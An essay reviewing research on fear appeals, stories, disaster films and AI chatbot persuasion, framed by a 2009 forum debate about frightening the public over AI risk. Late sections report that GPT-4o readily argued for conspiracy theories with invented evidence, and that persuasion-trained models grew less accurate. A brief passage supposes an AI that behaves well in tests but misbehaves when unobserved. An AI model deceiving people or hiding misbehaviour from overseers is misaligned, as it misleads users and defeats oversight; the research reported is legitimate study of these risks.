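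It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from fear, either. Researchers asked people how afraid they felt in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those 71, the messages had raised fear by a full standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Some of the messages may have worked through disgust or anger, or by informing people. One experiment, by Siero and colleagues (1984), told women that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer, and a more frightening version added, "You also run that risk!" A woman who examines herself after reading that is responding to the statistic as well as to fear. Where they could, Tannenbaum and colleagues used a comparison group that had received no message at all, so the 0.29 includes the effect of any information and reasons in the messages. Persuasion without reasoning would account for only part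 of it.

Did education or ability change the effect? Tannenbaum and colleagues did not test this, and they listed education, social class and personality among the questions that had received little attention. They did find that fear appeals worked slightly better on audiences with more women, by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points. The nearest thing to a test of education is a comparison of university students, for whom the average effect was 0.34, with the general population, for whom it was 0.14. That difference could be chance, and the two groups may have received different kinds of message. But it certainly doesn't suggest that educated people are hard to frighten into agreement. (Ted Brader, who experimented with frightening political advertisements, is an exception in this field because he did compare viewers by how much they knew about politics.)

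### Stories

If a pamphlet states that machines might turn on their makers, a sceptical reader can immediately question the claim. That is harder with a film, because viewers are busy following the characters and would have to break off from the story to argue. Often no character states the claim, so there is nothing definite to dispute. Viewers can go home with the impression that machines tend to turn on their makers without having considered whether that is true.

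Psychologists call this absorption "transportation", and they think it persuades partly by reducing counter-arguing, which means raising objections to a message. If so, fiction is a good example of persuasion without reasoning. True stories are a less clear example, because an account of a real accident is also evidence, though only of one accident.

Stories have a small effect on average. Shen, Sheer and Li, in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, combined 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of 0.063 between receiving a story and being persuaded. This is equivalent to roughly 0.13 standard deviations, less than half the average for fear appeals. If one person who received a story and one who didn't were picked at random, the first would be more persuaded about 54 times in 100. Stories in audio or video had a significant effect, but printed ones did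 not.

A particular story can have a much larger or smaller effect than that. The experiments in Blondé and Girandola's collection that compared personal stories with statistics or neutral information had effects ranging from −0.08 to 2.22. The largest came from De Wit and colleagues (2008), who gave 118 internet users either statistics or a personal testimonial about a health risk. An effect of 2.22 would mean that nearly everyone who read the testimonial had a stronger intention to act than the average person who read the statistics. No other effect in the collection is nearly as large, so it would be rash to plan a campaign that depends on one of that size.

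Most of this research compares an emotional message with a milder version of it, but testing the 2009 claim requires comparing emotional appeals with reasons. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 133 samples from 22 countries with 29,338 people, makes that comparison. In individualistic societies, appeals to emotion and appeals to people's beliefs about the facts were about equally persuasive. Emotional appeals had a relative advantage in collectivistic ones. If argument failed with most people while emotion succeeded, we'd expect emotion to have a clear lead everywhere. An average could still hide a minority who respond to only one kind of appeal, so this result counts against the strong version of the claim more than the weak one.

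None of these averages separates people by education, reasoning ability or need for cognition, so they aren't evidence that stories work better on people with less of any of these. The mechanism gives no strong reason to expect this either, since people who reason well also enjoy films, and following a plot and imagining oneself into it takes some mental effort.

### Two films and their audiences

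Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which people read or watched something because a researcher asked them to. A real campaign has to compete with everything else people could be doing. Two disaster films let researchers study audiences of millions.

On 20 November 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*). Of all homes with a television, 46 per cent were tuned in, as were 62 per cent of those with a television switched on. The Reagan administration had worried that the film would weaken the country's resolve and perhaps cause panic.

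Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random nationwide telephone surveys that evening, some before the broadcast and some after it. The surveys were only hours apart, so little else could have changed the public's mind between them. Many people had expected a large shift in attitudes to the arms race, but the study's subtitle, *The unexpected results of a televised drama*, suggests that this didn't happen.

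Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used a different method, surveying people at home two weeks before the broadcast and surveying the same people again afterwards. They also asked different questions, including how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They argued that reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's effect. A film might well leave opinions about the arms race unchanged and still change how often people think about nuclear war, or whether they feel able to do anything about it. In Witte's model, this last belief determines whether frightened people act.

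A much bolder claim has since become popular. In *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, Lowry wrote for CNN that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Surveys of the public can't refute this, because the film could have mattered by affecting a few powerful viewers. But "almost surely" is much too strong, because we can't observe what would have happened without the broadcast and so have no way to test the claim.

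*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, shows global warming shutting down a North Atlantic current, followed by extreme weather around the world and a new ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz commissioned nationally representative surveys of Americans for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow (2004)* in the week before the film opened and four weeks later. The later survey included extra viewers of the film so that he could compare them with people who had not seen it. He concluded that the film had considerably affected how viewers perceived the risk of global warming. Both groups reported high concern but less active worry, which he thought might explain why Americans said they cared about global warming but ranked it low among national priorities.

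These groups are hard to compare because people choose what to watch. Someone who buys a ticket to a film about a climate disaster may already be more worried about the climate than someone who doesn't. If viewers are more worried afterwards, the film may have caused all, some or none of the difference. Interviewing the same people before and after, as Schofield and Pavelchak did, helps because it shows how worried each person was beforehand. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who were already becoming more worried may have been more likely to watch.

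Surveying the whole public before and after a film avoids comparing viewers with non-viewers, but the non-viewers dilute the effect. Suppose one adult in ten sees a film, and it wins over eleven in every hundred viewers, the average effect of a fear appeal. National opinion would move by about one percentage point, too little for an ordinary survey of a thousand people to detect. *The Day After* reached roughly two in five Americans, so the same effect on viewers would have moved national opinion by between four and five points, which is roughly the smallest change that two surveys of a thousand people each could reliably detect. A survey that found no change would therefore rule out a mass conversion, but it could easily miss an effect as large as those in the laboratory.

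The main results of these studies describe viewers as a group, so they don't show whether the least educated or least reflective viewers were the most affected. Simply comparing viewers by education wouldn't settle that either, because people with different levels of education may also watch for different reasons. A physics teacher might go to *The Day After Tomorrow* to count the mistakes, while her students go because it looks exciting. If the students came out more worried than she did, that could be because they knew less physics or because they had gone to be frightened.

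## Do people who have been frightened check, act or forget?

In reply to Yudkowsky's joke about searchable mailing lists, Roko claimed that the people most moved by a gory demonstration wouldn't research it online.

The claim could mean that the audience will not find out that someone planned to frighten them, or that they will not look into whether AI is really dangerous. Someone might spend a week reading about AI after the show and never come across an old forum thread about its organisers, while someone with no interest in AI might learn from a newspaper that the show was a stunt.

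### Finding out about the plan

A plan on a public website stays secret only if nobody who finds it tells anyone else. If 1,000 people see the show and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the thread, the chance that none of them finds it is about 1 in 23,000. People who were less moved by the show, or who weren't there, could find it too. A journalist writing about a robot crucifixion would routinely look up the organisers, and a company that made robots would have even more reason to. In 2026 a viewer can also ask a chatbot who staged the show and why, though the answer may be wrong.

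Frightened people might even help to spread the news. PsyPost's *Heightened anxiety makes people more prone to share claims on social media* (2023) reports a study by Isabelle Freiling and colleagues, whose main result is in the title. But anxiety can also lead them to share the show itself, not just its exposure. Someone who shares a clip of the robot on Monday may never see Friday's article about how the organisers planned it.

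So Roko could be right that many of the most frightened viewers would never find out. That wouldn't protect the organisers, because they would also need the support of officials and AI researchers, who are much more likely to hear about the article. jimmy had a similar worry in the comments on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*. He thought publicity could do more harm than good if it linked the cause with "nut jobs", because more rational people might then ignore it.

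### Why fear might make people curious

The claim about curiosity conflicts with affective intelligence theory, a well-known theory of political emotion that George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in a book in 2000. They proposed that people have two emotional systems, which often work outside awareness. One responds to how familiar routines are going. While things go well, people feel enthusiastic and carry on as before, which in politics usually means supporting their usual party. The other system responds to threats and produces anxiety.

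Suppose a woman has always voted Democrat and hardly follows the news. She hears that the Democratic governor may close the hospital where her husband gets his dialysis. According to the theory, her anxiety interrupts her habit of voting Democrat. She reads about the plan, compares the candidates, and may vote for someone else. If the theory is right, frightened people should be more likely than calm people to look things up, the reverse of what Roko expected.

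Marcus and colleagues supported this with American election surveys from 1980 to 1996, in which anxious voters relied less on their party loyalties. But surveys taken at one time can't easily show whether the anxiety was the cause. A recession might make a president's supporters anxious and also make them desert him, even if the anxiety itself had no effect. Or people who had already turned against him might become anxious about him as a result. *The Anxious and Ambivalent Partisan* reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem. The researchers made some members of a national sample of Americans anxious, then asked everyone in the sample what they liked and disliked about Barack Obama. As the theory predicts, the anxious people brought up more current considerations.

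### Frightening music in a campaign advertisement

Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, tested whether advertisements could have these effects during a real election. He recruited 286 adults in the ten weeks before the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, telling them the study was about learning from television news. They watched a local news programme whose commercial break included an advertisement for one of the two candidates.

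In the main fear experiment, everyone heard a script about how crime or failing schools threatened local children. One group heard it over plain pictures of towns and government buildings, with no music. The other heard the same words with tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. Brader ran a parallel experiment on enthusiasm, adding uplifting music and colourful pictures of children to a cheerful script. Each experiment had just under 120 people.

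These are the changes that the music and pictures made, in percentage points:

| What viewers did | Frightening music and pictures | Uplifting music and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered a related news item | +21 | −13 (could be chance) |
| Wanted to hear more about related issues | +16 (could be chance) | +8 (could be chance) |
| Switched to the advertised candidate | +26 | −10 (could be chance) |
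| Kept the preference they came with | −8 (could be chance) | +16 |
| Definitely intended to vote | +8 (could be chance) | +29 |

The related news item, shown after the advertisement, previewed a report on elementary schools. Frightened viewers remembered it more often but were no better at remembering unrelated items, so the fear seems to have directed their attention to the subject of the threat. The uplifting version made people more eager to vote and firmer in their existing preference. Both results fit affective intelligence theory fairly well.

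However, they are weak evidence about checking. Someone who notices an item about schools in a programme she is already watching hasn't checked what the advertisement told her about schools. The experiment's closest measure of checking was whether viewers wanted to hear more, and the increase in that was small enough to be due to chance. The frightened viewers were also no better than the others at remembering the advertisement and whom it supported. Many of them had changed their minds before they could look anything up.

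They had also changed their minds regardless of which candidate the advertisement supported. Brader made two versions of each script by swapping the names, so that Scott Harshbarger supported tougher sentences for violent criminals and Patricia McGovern opposed them, or the other way round. The two versions couldn't both be true. (He told the participants about the deception at the end.)

Brader takes his results as a sign that fear made viewers reason from current information instead of habit. He estimated that viewers' initial preference contributed 21 per cent to their choice of candidate if they saw the plain version of the advertisement, but only 2 per cent if they saw the frightening one. The share for their views of the candidates' qualities and handling of the issues rose from 46 to 75 per cent. But those issues included crime and education, which the advertisement had just told them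 about. Viewers who simply believed the advertisement would rate its candidate better on crime and also vote for that candidate, which would produce much the same statistics. Fear may well have weakened old loyalties, but the results don't show that viewers then chose for good reasons.

### Which viewers did fear move most?

Brader's 2006 book, *Campaigning for Hearts and Minds*, reports that emotional advertisements influenced politically informed people more easily than less involved people. The 2005 paper mentions that fear also increased motivation much more among viewers who knew a lot about politics. Roko, by contrast, assumed that less clever people would be moved most.

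One possible reason is that someone who knows what a governor can do about crime can see how a bad governor would harm her, while a person who couldn't name either candidate may just see some unpleasant pictures. *Disentangling the Sophistication-Emotion Link* suggests instead that strong political emotions come from interest in politics and from confidence in one's own knowledge. If so, some of the people a campaign frightens most may fail to check its claims because they think they already know the subject, which is a reason Roko didn't consider.

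Brader's result concerns knowledge of politics, so we can't infer from it whether people who reason well are easier or harder to frighten. It is also about elections, and few people in 2009 knew as much about AI as an ordinary newspaper reader knows about a governor's race. But it is a reason not to assume that the viewers who are most moved will be the least sophisticated.

There is better support for a weaker claim, that checking depends on wanting to know. In *The relationship between information processing style and information seeking*, researchers gave 2,960 adults some information about Salmonella and counted how many further pieces each person asked for. People who preferred to analyse things asked for more, which is roughly what we'd expect if the claim is true.

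### What anxious people look for

People who say they want to know more don't always go and find out. The University of Michigan's *Powerful emotions affect how voters seek political information* (2008) describes two experiments by Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and colleagues, who gave people online information about George W. Bush and John Kerry, the 2004 presidential candidates. In one experiment, the researchers first used a series of questions to make some people anxious, angry or enthusiastic, and others relaxed. All three emotional groups said they were more interested in the campaign than the relaxed group did, the anxious group most of all, but they then spent less time on the information.

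The other experiment gave more support to affective intelligence theory. Valentino and colleagues showed people realistic political threats, which aroused several emotions, and found that only anxiety led them to look for more information and learn more. Valentino concluded that outrage might damage an informed public more than fear does. That seems reasonable, and it matters for the robot show because a public killing might anger people at least as much as it worried them.

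Anxiety may also make people curious only in some circumstances. *Anxiety Selectively Increases Information-Seeking in Response to Large Changes* reports two small laboratory studies in which anxious people looked for more information after large changes, but not in general. The first public killing by a robot would presumably count as a large change.

Anxious people who do look for information tend to favor threatening stories. Albertson and Gadarian (2015), in *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, asked some Americans to list what worried them about immigration and others simply to list their thoughts about it. Everyone then used a mock news website with stories about immigration and other subjects. Some of the immigration stories were threatening, such as those about crime. The anxious people chose more stories about immigration, as affective intelligence theory predicts.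 But they were especially drawn to the threatening ones, and were more likely to remember and agree with them.

*Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, the last chapter of Albertson and Gadarian's book *Anxious Politics*, adds that anxious Republicans and anxious Democrats both read the threatening stories, but only the Republicans became more likely to remember and agree with them. This is some evidence against the idea that anxiety makes people set their party loyalties aside.

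Albertson and Gadarian suggest that anxious people seek out threatening information because it seems more useful for avoiding harm. That is often sensible, since if a doctor tells you that a mole may be cancerous, you have more reason to read about melanoma than about harmless moles. But favoring threatening information is a poor way to find out whether the threat is real. Someone who came home from the robot show and read six articles about killer robots would have done some research but might never see the case that the danger was remote.

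Looking at the other side doesn't guarantee an open mind either. In the University of Michigan's *People seek balanced political information to defend their positions*, 56 per cent of partisans using a closed set of campaign pages looked at the opposing candidate's information. The researchers thought these partisans did so to defend their own views. The figure would probably be lower outside a laboratory, where people could read about something other than politics. Frightened people may not get much help from arguing with their neighbours. *Emotion, Motivation, and Social Information Seeking About Politics* finds that fear poorly predicts whether people discuss politics with someone who disagrees with them.

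People can check a claim by asking someone they trust instead of investigating it themselves. In Albertson and Gadarian's studies of flu and smallpox, anxiety made people trust doctors and federal health agencies more. Asking an expert is a good way to check a medical claim and needs no special cleverness, but it depends on choosing the right expert. *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship* gives the example of parents worried about autism who trusted Andrew Wakefield, a doctor whose study linked a childhood vaccine to the condition. Other researchers later discredited the study, but by then it may have contributed to outbreaks of measles.

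The same chapter reports that Democrats who wrote down their worries about immigration moved towards Republican policies, but those who watched anti-immigration advertisements with ominous music and pictures did not. Albertson and Gadarian think that people resist a frightening message when they can see that someone is trying to persuade them. The comparison is imperfect because the studies are from different years. But if Albertson and Gadarian are right, viewers could resist the robot show without finding the 2009 thread. They would only have to suspect that somebody had put it on to change their minds, which the man on a cross makes fairly obvious.

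### Does the effect last?

Brader measured people's reactions within the same session, and warns that a burst of motivation is likely to fade if nothing renews it. Opposing candidates also run their own advertisements. Albertson and Gadarian didn't follow up with their participants, so they can't say how long the effects of anxiety last. These experiments show that fear can change what people think for an hour or so, but someone who wants careful policy on AI needs the public to care for years.

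In the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed with little thought should fade sooner. A listener who has worked through an argument has linked its conclusion to other things she knows, so if she forgets it she can often work it out again. Someone who agreed because the speaker was famous has no other reason to hold the opinion, and may change her mind when another famous person says the opposite.

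Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) tested this with people who scored high or low on need for cognition. An advertisement made both groups about equally favourable to a product at first, but two days later the people who enjoyed thinking had kept more of the change. In a second experiment, their new opinion about the safety of a food additive also held up better against an opposing message. Opinions that people have thought about seem to predict behaviour better too. Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues (1986) found that views of the candidates in the 1984 presidential election predicted votes better among people who scored high on need for cognition. But those people may also have followed the campaign more closely, so the extra thinking wasn't necessarily the cause.

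A frightening message may affect people's opinions after the fright has passed. Someone who becomes anxious may start to read and think, and then their opinion no longer depends on the fright. Albertson and Gadarian point out that an advertisement whose own effect fades quickly could still have a lasting influence through what people read while anxious. If they mostly read threatening stories, they may end up with a lasting opinion and one-sided reasons for it.

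Some goals don't need a lasting opinion. A vaccination campaign succeeds if people stay worried until their appointment, and fear appeals tend to work better when they recommend doing something once. A referendum might be similar. But it's hard to think of any single thing a frightened member of the public could do that would make AI safe.

### Acting on the wrong thing

mattnewport expected widespread concern to produce useless or even harmful responses, and gave unplugging a phone charger as an example of a useless one. The physicist David MacKay, whose book on energy Roko had recommended, calculated that switching a charger off for a day saves about as much energy as a car uses in one second. mattnewport also said he couldn't see what an ordinary person could do about AI, other than give money to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on friendly AI.

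Another commenter on *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* imagined one of these. If everybody came to accept that AI was dangerous, people might start to disapprove of using Wolfram Alpha, a website that answers factual and mathematical questions, because it seemed too much like AI. jimmy reported a milder case, a roommate who had agreed that the risks of AI were a big deal but didn't connect this with what he gave to charity. jimmy didn't expect him to do anything differently.

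A more encouraging example in the thread came from a commenter who credited government propaganda about seat belts and drunk driving with much of the fall in American road deaths over the previous fifty years. Cars and roads also became safer, so the campaigns don't explain all of it. But they promoted precautions that work. A driver who wears a seat belt only because everyone else does is as well protected as one who has thought about the physics of a crash. Nobody in the thread suggested a comparable precaution for AI.

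One reply to mattnewport is that the public can act through politics. One commenter argued that voters had to understand the problem because the people who fund research answer to politicians, and politicians answer to voters. Anxiety may help to get voters involved. The University of Florida's *New Studies* summarises research in which more anxious people sought more information, had more confidence in their own political abilities and, through these, took part in politics more. The researchers used surveys of the same election cycle from 2020 and 2021, so it is again hard to be sure the anxiety came first.

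The policies that anxious people then support depend a good deal on who offers them protection. In the studies collected in *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, people anxious about smallpox supported the measures that health agencies recommend against an epidemic. People anxious about the climate, including Republicans, supported Democratic policies such as stricter fuel efficiency standards. People worried about terrorism supported George W. Bush's hawkish policies, which few prominent people opposed at first. In each case, a policy was already available that its supporters could present as protection. A campaigner who frightens the public about AI without offering a remedy may therefore help others who already have one.

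Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has described how this could go wrong. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful, and that building it in a hurry could be dangerous for everyone. The first point is easier to understand, and the second makes little sense without it, so you begin there. Your friend is convinced, and concludes that the people or countries he likes should build it first. He then helps them build it as fast as possible, which makes the problem worse.

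Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but he doesn't say which ones, so it is hard to judge how common it is. He is particularly worried about people in and around governments, who are used to thinking about rival countries. He would still like people to talk about AI, and to explain that a badly designed AI could harm the people who built it, because someone who understands that has a reason to slow down even if they are ahead.

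The details of a demonstration affect what its audience learns. *The Terminator* at least shows machines turning on their makers. Roko's suggestion of a show with the latest military robots might have conveyed nearly the opposite. If a robot kills the person its operator has chosen, the audience has seen a weapon that works, and some of them will want their own army to have it. A commenter in the same thread described a similar case from 1967. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded an early mobile robot called Shakey, and the commenter's father remembered that the grant proposals usually implied that robot soldiers were coming soon. This is only a family recollection, but the applicants evidently expected the prospect of robot soldiers to attract funding.

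Karnofsky also worries that when the frightening incidents stop, people with a poor understanding of why AI might be dangerous may be too quick to decide that the problem has gone away. An AI system could behave well in tests because its developers have made it safe, or because it has learned to misbehave only when nobody will notice. Someone who pictured the danger only as a robot with a hammer would be equally reassured in both cases.

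## Can the same people be reached by reasons?

Roko and Nesov considered other methods because they thought argument would fail with most people. Believers in conspiracy theories are a hard test of that view, since psychologists have often treated them as the standard example of people whom evidence can't persuade. The usual explanation is that a conspiracy theory gives its believers something they want, perhaps certainty or a sense of control, and they keep believing it whatever the facts are.

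### Arguing with believers

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this account by having American adults argue online with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The AI summarized the theory in a statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

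They were then assigned to conversations at random. In the first experiment, 60 per cent had three rounds of conversation with the AI about their theory. The AI had read their reasons and tried to show them that the theory was false. The other 40 per cent, the control group, talked to it about something neutral. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took about eight minutes.

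Belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who argued about their theory than in the control group. Just over a quarter of those who argued ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. A second experiment produced a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with the first group after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the theory. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

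However, most people did not give up their theory. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, compares them to junk food, which leaves you hungry after you eat it. He thinks that after the conversation, people still had the longings that led them to these beliefs.

In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, also formally warned readers about problems with the data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the rules for screening participants differed between the article and the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gives results of much the same size. In September 2026 they issued a corrected version of the public data, *Data from: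 Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The number of believers in the main analyses drops from 2,190 to 2,044, and the summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20 per cent. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 come from the original article, so they may change a little.

Other data also support the result. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced it in two experiments. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tried the method on theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.9 points more than in their control group, about half the effect in the first 2024 experiment. When they told participants that the chatbot was human, the difference rose to 13.8 points. In *Dialogues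 with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) also found that the conversations worked on people who thought they were talking to a person. So believers were probably not just deferring to a machine they thought was neutral.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in theories that were only days old. They recruited 1,514 believers after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that a conversation lowered belief by around seven points. A fact sheet with 15 items and their sources had a fifth to a seventh of that effect, perhaps because a general list can miss what convinced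 a particular person. When little was known about an event, the chatbot mostly warned against jumping to conclusions and asked people to question their own evidence, which is reasoning even though it supplies few facts.

### Taking out the evidence

These conversations contained more than evidence. The chatbot was polite and patient, and it wrote at length. To find out what did the work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran the conversation with 1,290 believers and changed one feature at a time:

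| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The others may matter a little, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

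The last row comes close to testing the 2009 claim, because it shows how similar people responded to something other than reasons. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In nine in ten of its opening messages, it asked the believer to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points. In a second experiment with 903 believers, it fell by 1.4 points among people who had only talked about something unrelated, so the appeals to feeling may have achieved very little.

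However, a request for empathy in a chat window is very different from a robot nailing a man to a cross. A language model may also be better at producing facts than at moving people. And the instruction removed facts, sources and logical objections together, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. The experiment does show that these believers didn't just need someone to stop arguing and appeal to their emotions.

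Albertson and Gadarian suspected that people resist a frightening advertisement once they see that somebody is trying to persuade them. But believers who were warned that the AI was trying to persuade them changed their views nearly as much as those who weren't. If that holds more widely, campaigners who rely on evidence have less to fear from an audience that finds their plan online.

Participants who changed their minds mostly said that the facts and logic had persuaded them. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what persuades them (they overrate vivid messages, for instance) and would presumably rather credit a fact than a friendly tone. The experimental comparison is much better evidence, and it fits a finding that Costello and colleagues cite. In the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, AI canvassers became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from making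 factual claims.

In the second experiment, one message written in reply to the person's own reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of the full dialogue, so a long conversation wasn't essential. A human campaigner could write such a message if they knew enough about the theory the person believed, but few people know that much about subjects as different as the Kennedy assassination and the melting point of steel.

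### Who changed their minds?

None of this would trouble Nesov if the people who moved were the able reasoners, but education did not consistently affect how far people moved in the 2024 study. People moved further if they had more trust in AI or in institutions. Education made no significant difference in the 2026 experiment either, though the estimate leaned towards less educated people changing their minds more.

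Thinking style seems to matter somewhat. Costello and colleagues looked again at participants in the 2024 study who had completed a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them. The conversation's effect was about 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in the score. But people one standard deviation below the average still moved by 12.2 points more than the control group. Participants completed the questionnaire about twelve days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have led some of them to describe themselves as more open-minded. The pattern resembles the one for need for cognition, where people who enjoyed thinking less were at most slightly less sensitive to good arguments.

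These studies provide weak evidence about the people least able to reason. In *Just the Facts*, 56 per cent of participants had a degree, compared with 36 per cent of Americans in general. The researchers also excluded people who wrote incoherently or failed an attention check. Nobody measured reasoning ability directly, and education is only a rough guide to it. The 2024 researchers repeated their experiment with a supplier whose respondents tend to be inattentive, and still found an effect of 11 points. That addresses inattention, but it isn't evidence about people who would struggle to follow the argument at all.

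The method also suits some believers better than others. Participants had to be able to explain why they believed, and someone with only a vague sense that the government hides things gives the AI much less to answer.

Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) argues more broadly, from survey experiments on political issues, that when different groups receive the same information, their views tend to move in the same direction and by similar, fairly small amounts. Groups can therefore keep disagreeing even when both are persuaded. Suppose 30 per cent of one party and 60 per cent of another support a policy, and an article raises both figures by five points. The gap is still 30 points, so a casual observer might conclude that the article persuaded no one.

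Coppock's claim is about group averages, and people within a group may differ a lot. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI. Of the 84 people whose opinions they sorted into two patterns, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. Conversations with more appeals to emotion were more likely to follow the second pattern, which is slight evidence for Roko's view. But the sample is tiny, and the sorting method will divide any set of people into two groups when set to find two. In a separate analysis, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, and neither logic nor emotion had a clear relationship with it.

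### Persuasive and wrong

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on argument, but the AI in these experiments was usually arguing for the truth. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the claims they checked from the 2024 study as true. Other experiments show that the same style of argument can also persuade people when the claims are much less accurate.

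The largest of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. The researchers wanted to learn whether bigger models, or models that tailored their messages to each person, would be dangerously persuasive. Size and tailoring both made less difference than training a model specifically to persuade, which raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, or choosing good instructions, which raised it by up to 27 per cent. These methods worked by getting the models to produce more information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the same methods made the models less accurate.

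The false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. A model that has to produce one fact after another may run out of good ones, and the true ones could still have done most of the persuading. But the errors evidently didn't put people off enough to cancel the benefit.

The quantity of information also seems to explain why AI now persuades better than skilled people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued by text for positions on British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. On a 100-point scale, ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3, and the AI, which was instructed to persuade by providing information, by about 13.

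The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters improved to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

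This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which shorter replies worked as well as long ones. But its brief version still made about 18 claims per conversation and replied at machine speed. Perhaps more claims add little beyond some point, and 51-word replies contain too few to reach it. Political opinions may also differ from conspiracy beliefs, where a single well-chosen fact can remove someone's main reason for the belief.

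The AI's advantage over humans was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This fits Zaller's point that people who know little about a subject have little with which to counter a message once they receive it. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that information has little effect on uninformed people.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether truth gives an arguer any advantage. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI that was allowed to lie then argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6.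 An ordinary version of the model, GPT-4o, complied with the instructions just as readily and had similar effects. On average, then, this was a symmetric method, meaning one that works equally well for true and false claims.

One participant gave roughly even odds that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aeroplanes. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence in the claim rose from 49 to 99.

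In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the AI's checkable claims in favour of the theories were false, yet people rated its arguments as stronger than the arguments against. This could happen because a listener can judge fairly well whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but can't check whether the premises are true, at least during a short chat. If a laboratory had found mind-altering chemicals in the trails behind aeroplanes, that would support the theory, but the listener can't tell whether any laboratory did. So people may reason quite well from what they hear and still end up believing something false. A liar also has an advantage, since he can invent whichever premises would best support his conclusion.

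Such a message looks like rational persuasion, but the evidence it offers is fake. Nesov suggests judging a method by whether it brings the listener closer to the truth. That test classifies this case better than one based on whether the message contains arguments.

When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims, arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but arguments in favour became much weaker, raising belief by only 4.6 points. Belief still rose, even though nine in ten of the theories were false and only about 6 per cent of the claims in their favour were now false. This looks like misleading people without lying. For example, an advocate of the theory that NASA faked the moon landings could truthfully mention that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, and leave out everything else.

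More argument did weaken the false beliefs. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI went through the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In a later experiment, the participant whose belief in the aeroplane theory had reached 99 ended at 10. Outside an experiment, though, nobody is obliged to provide such a correction.

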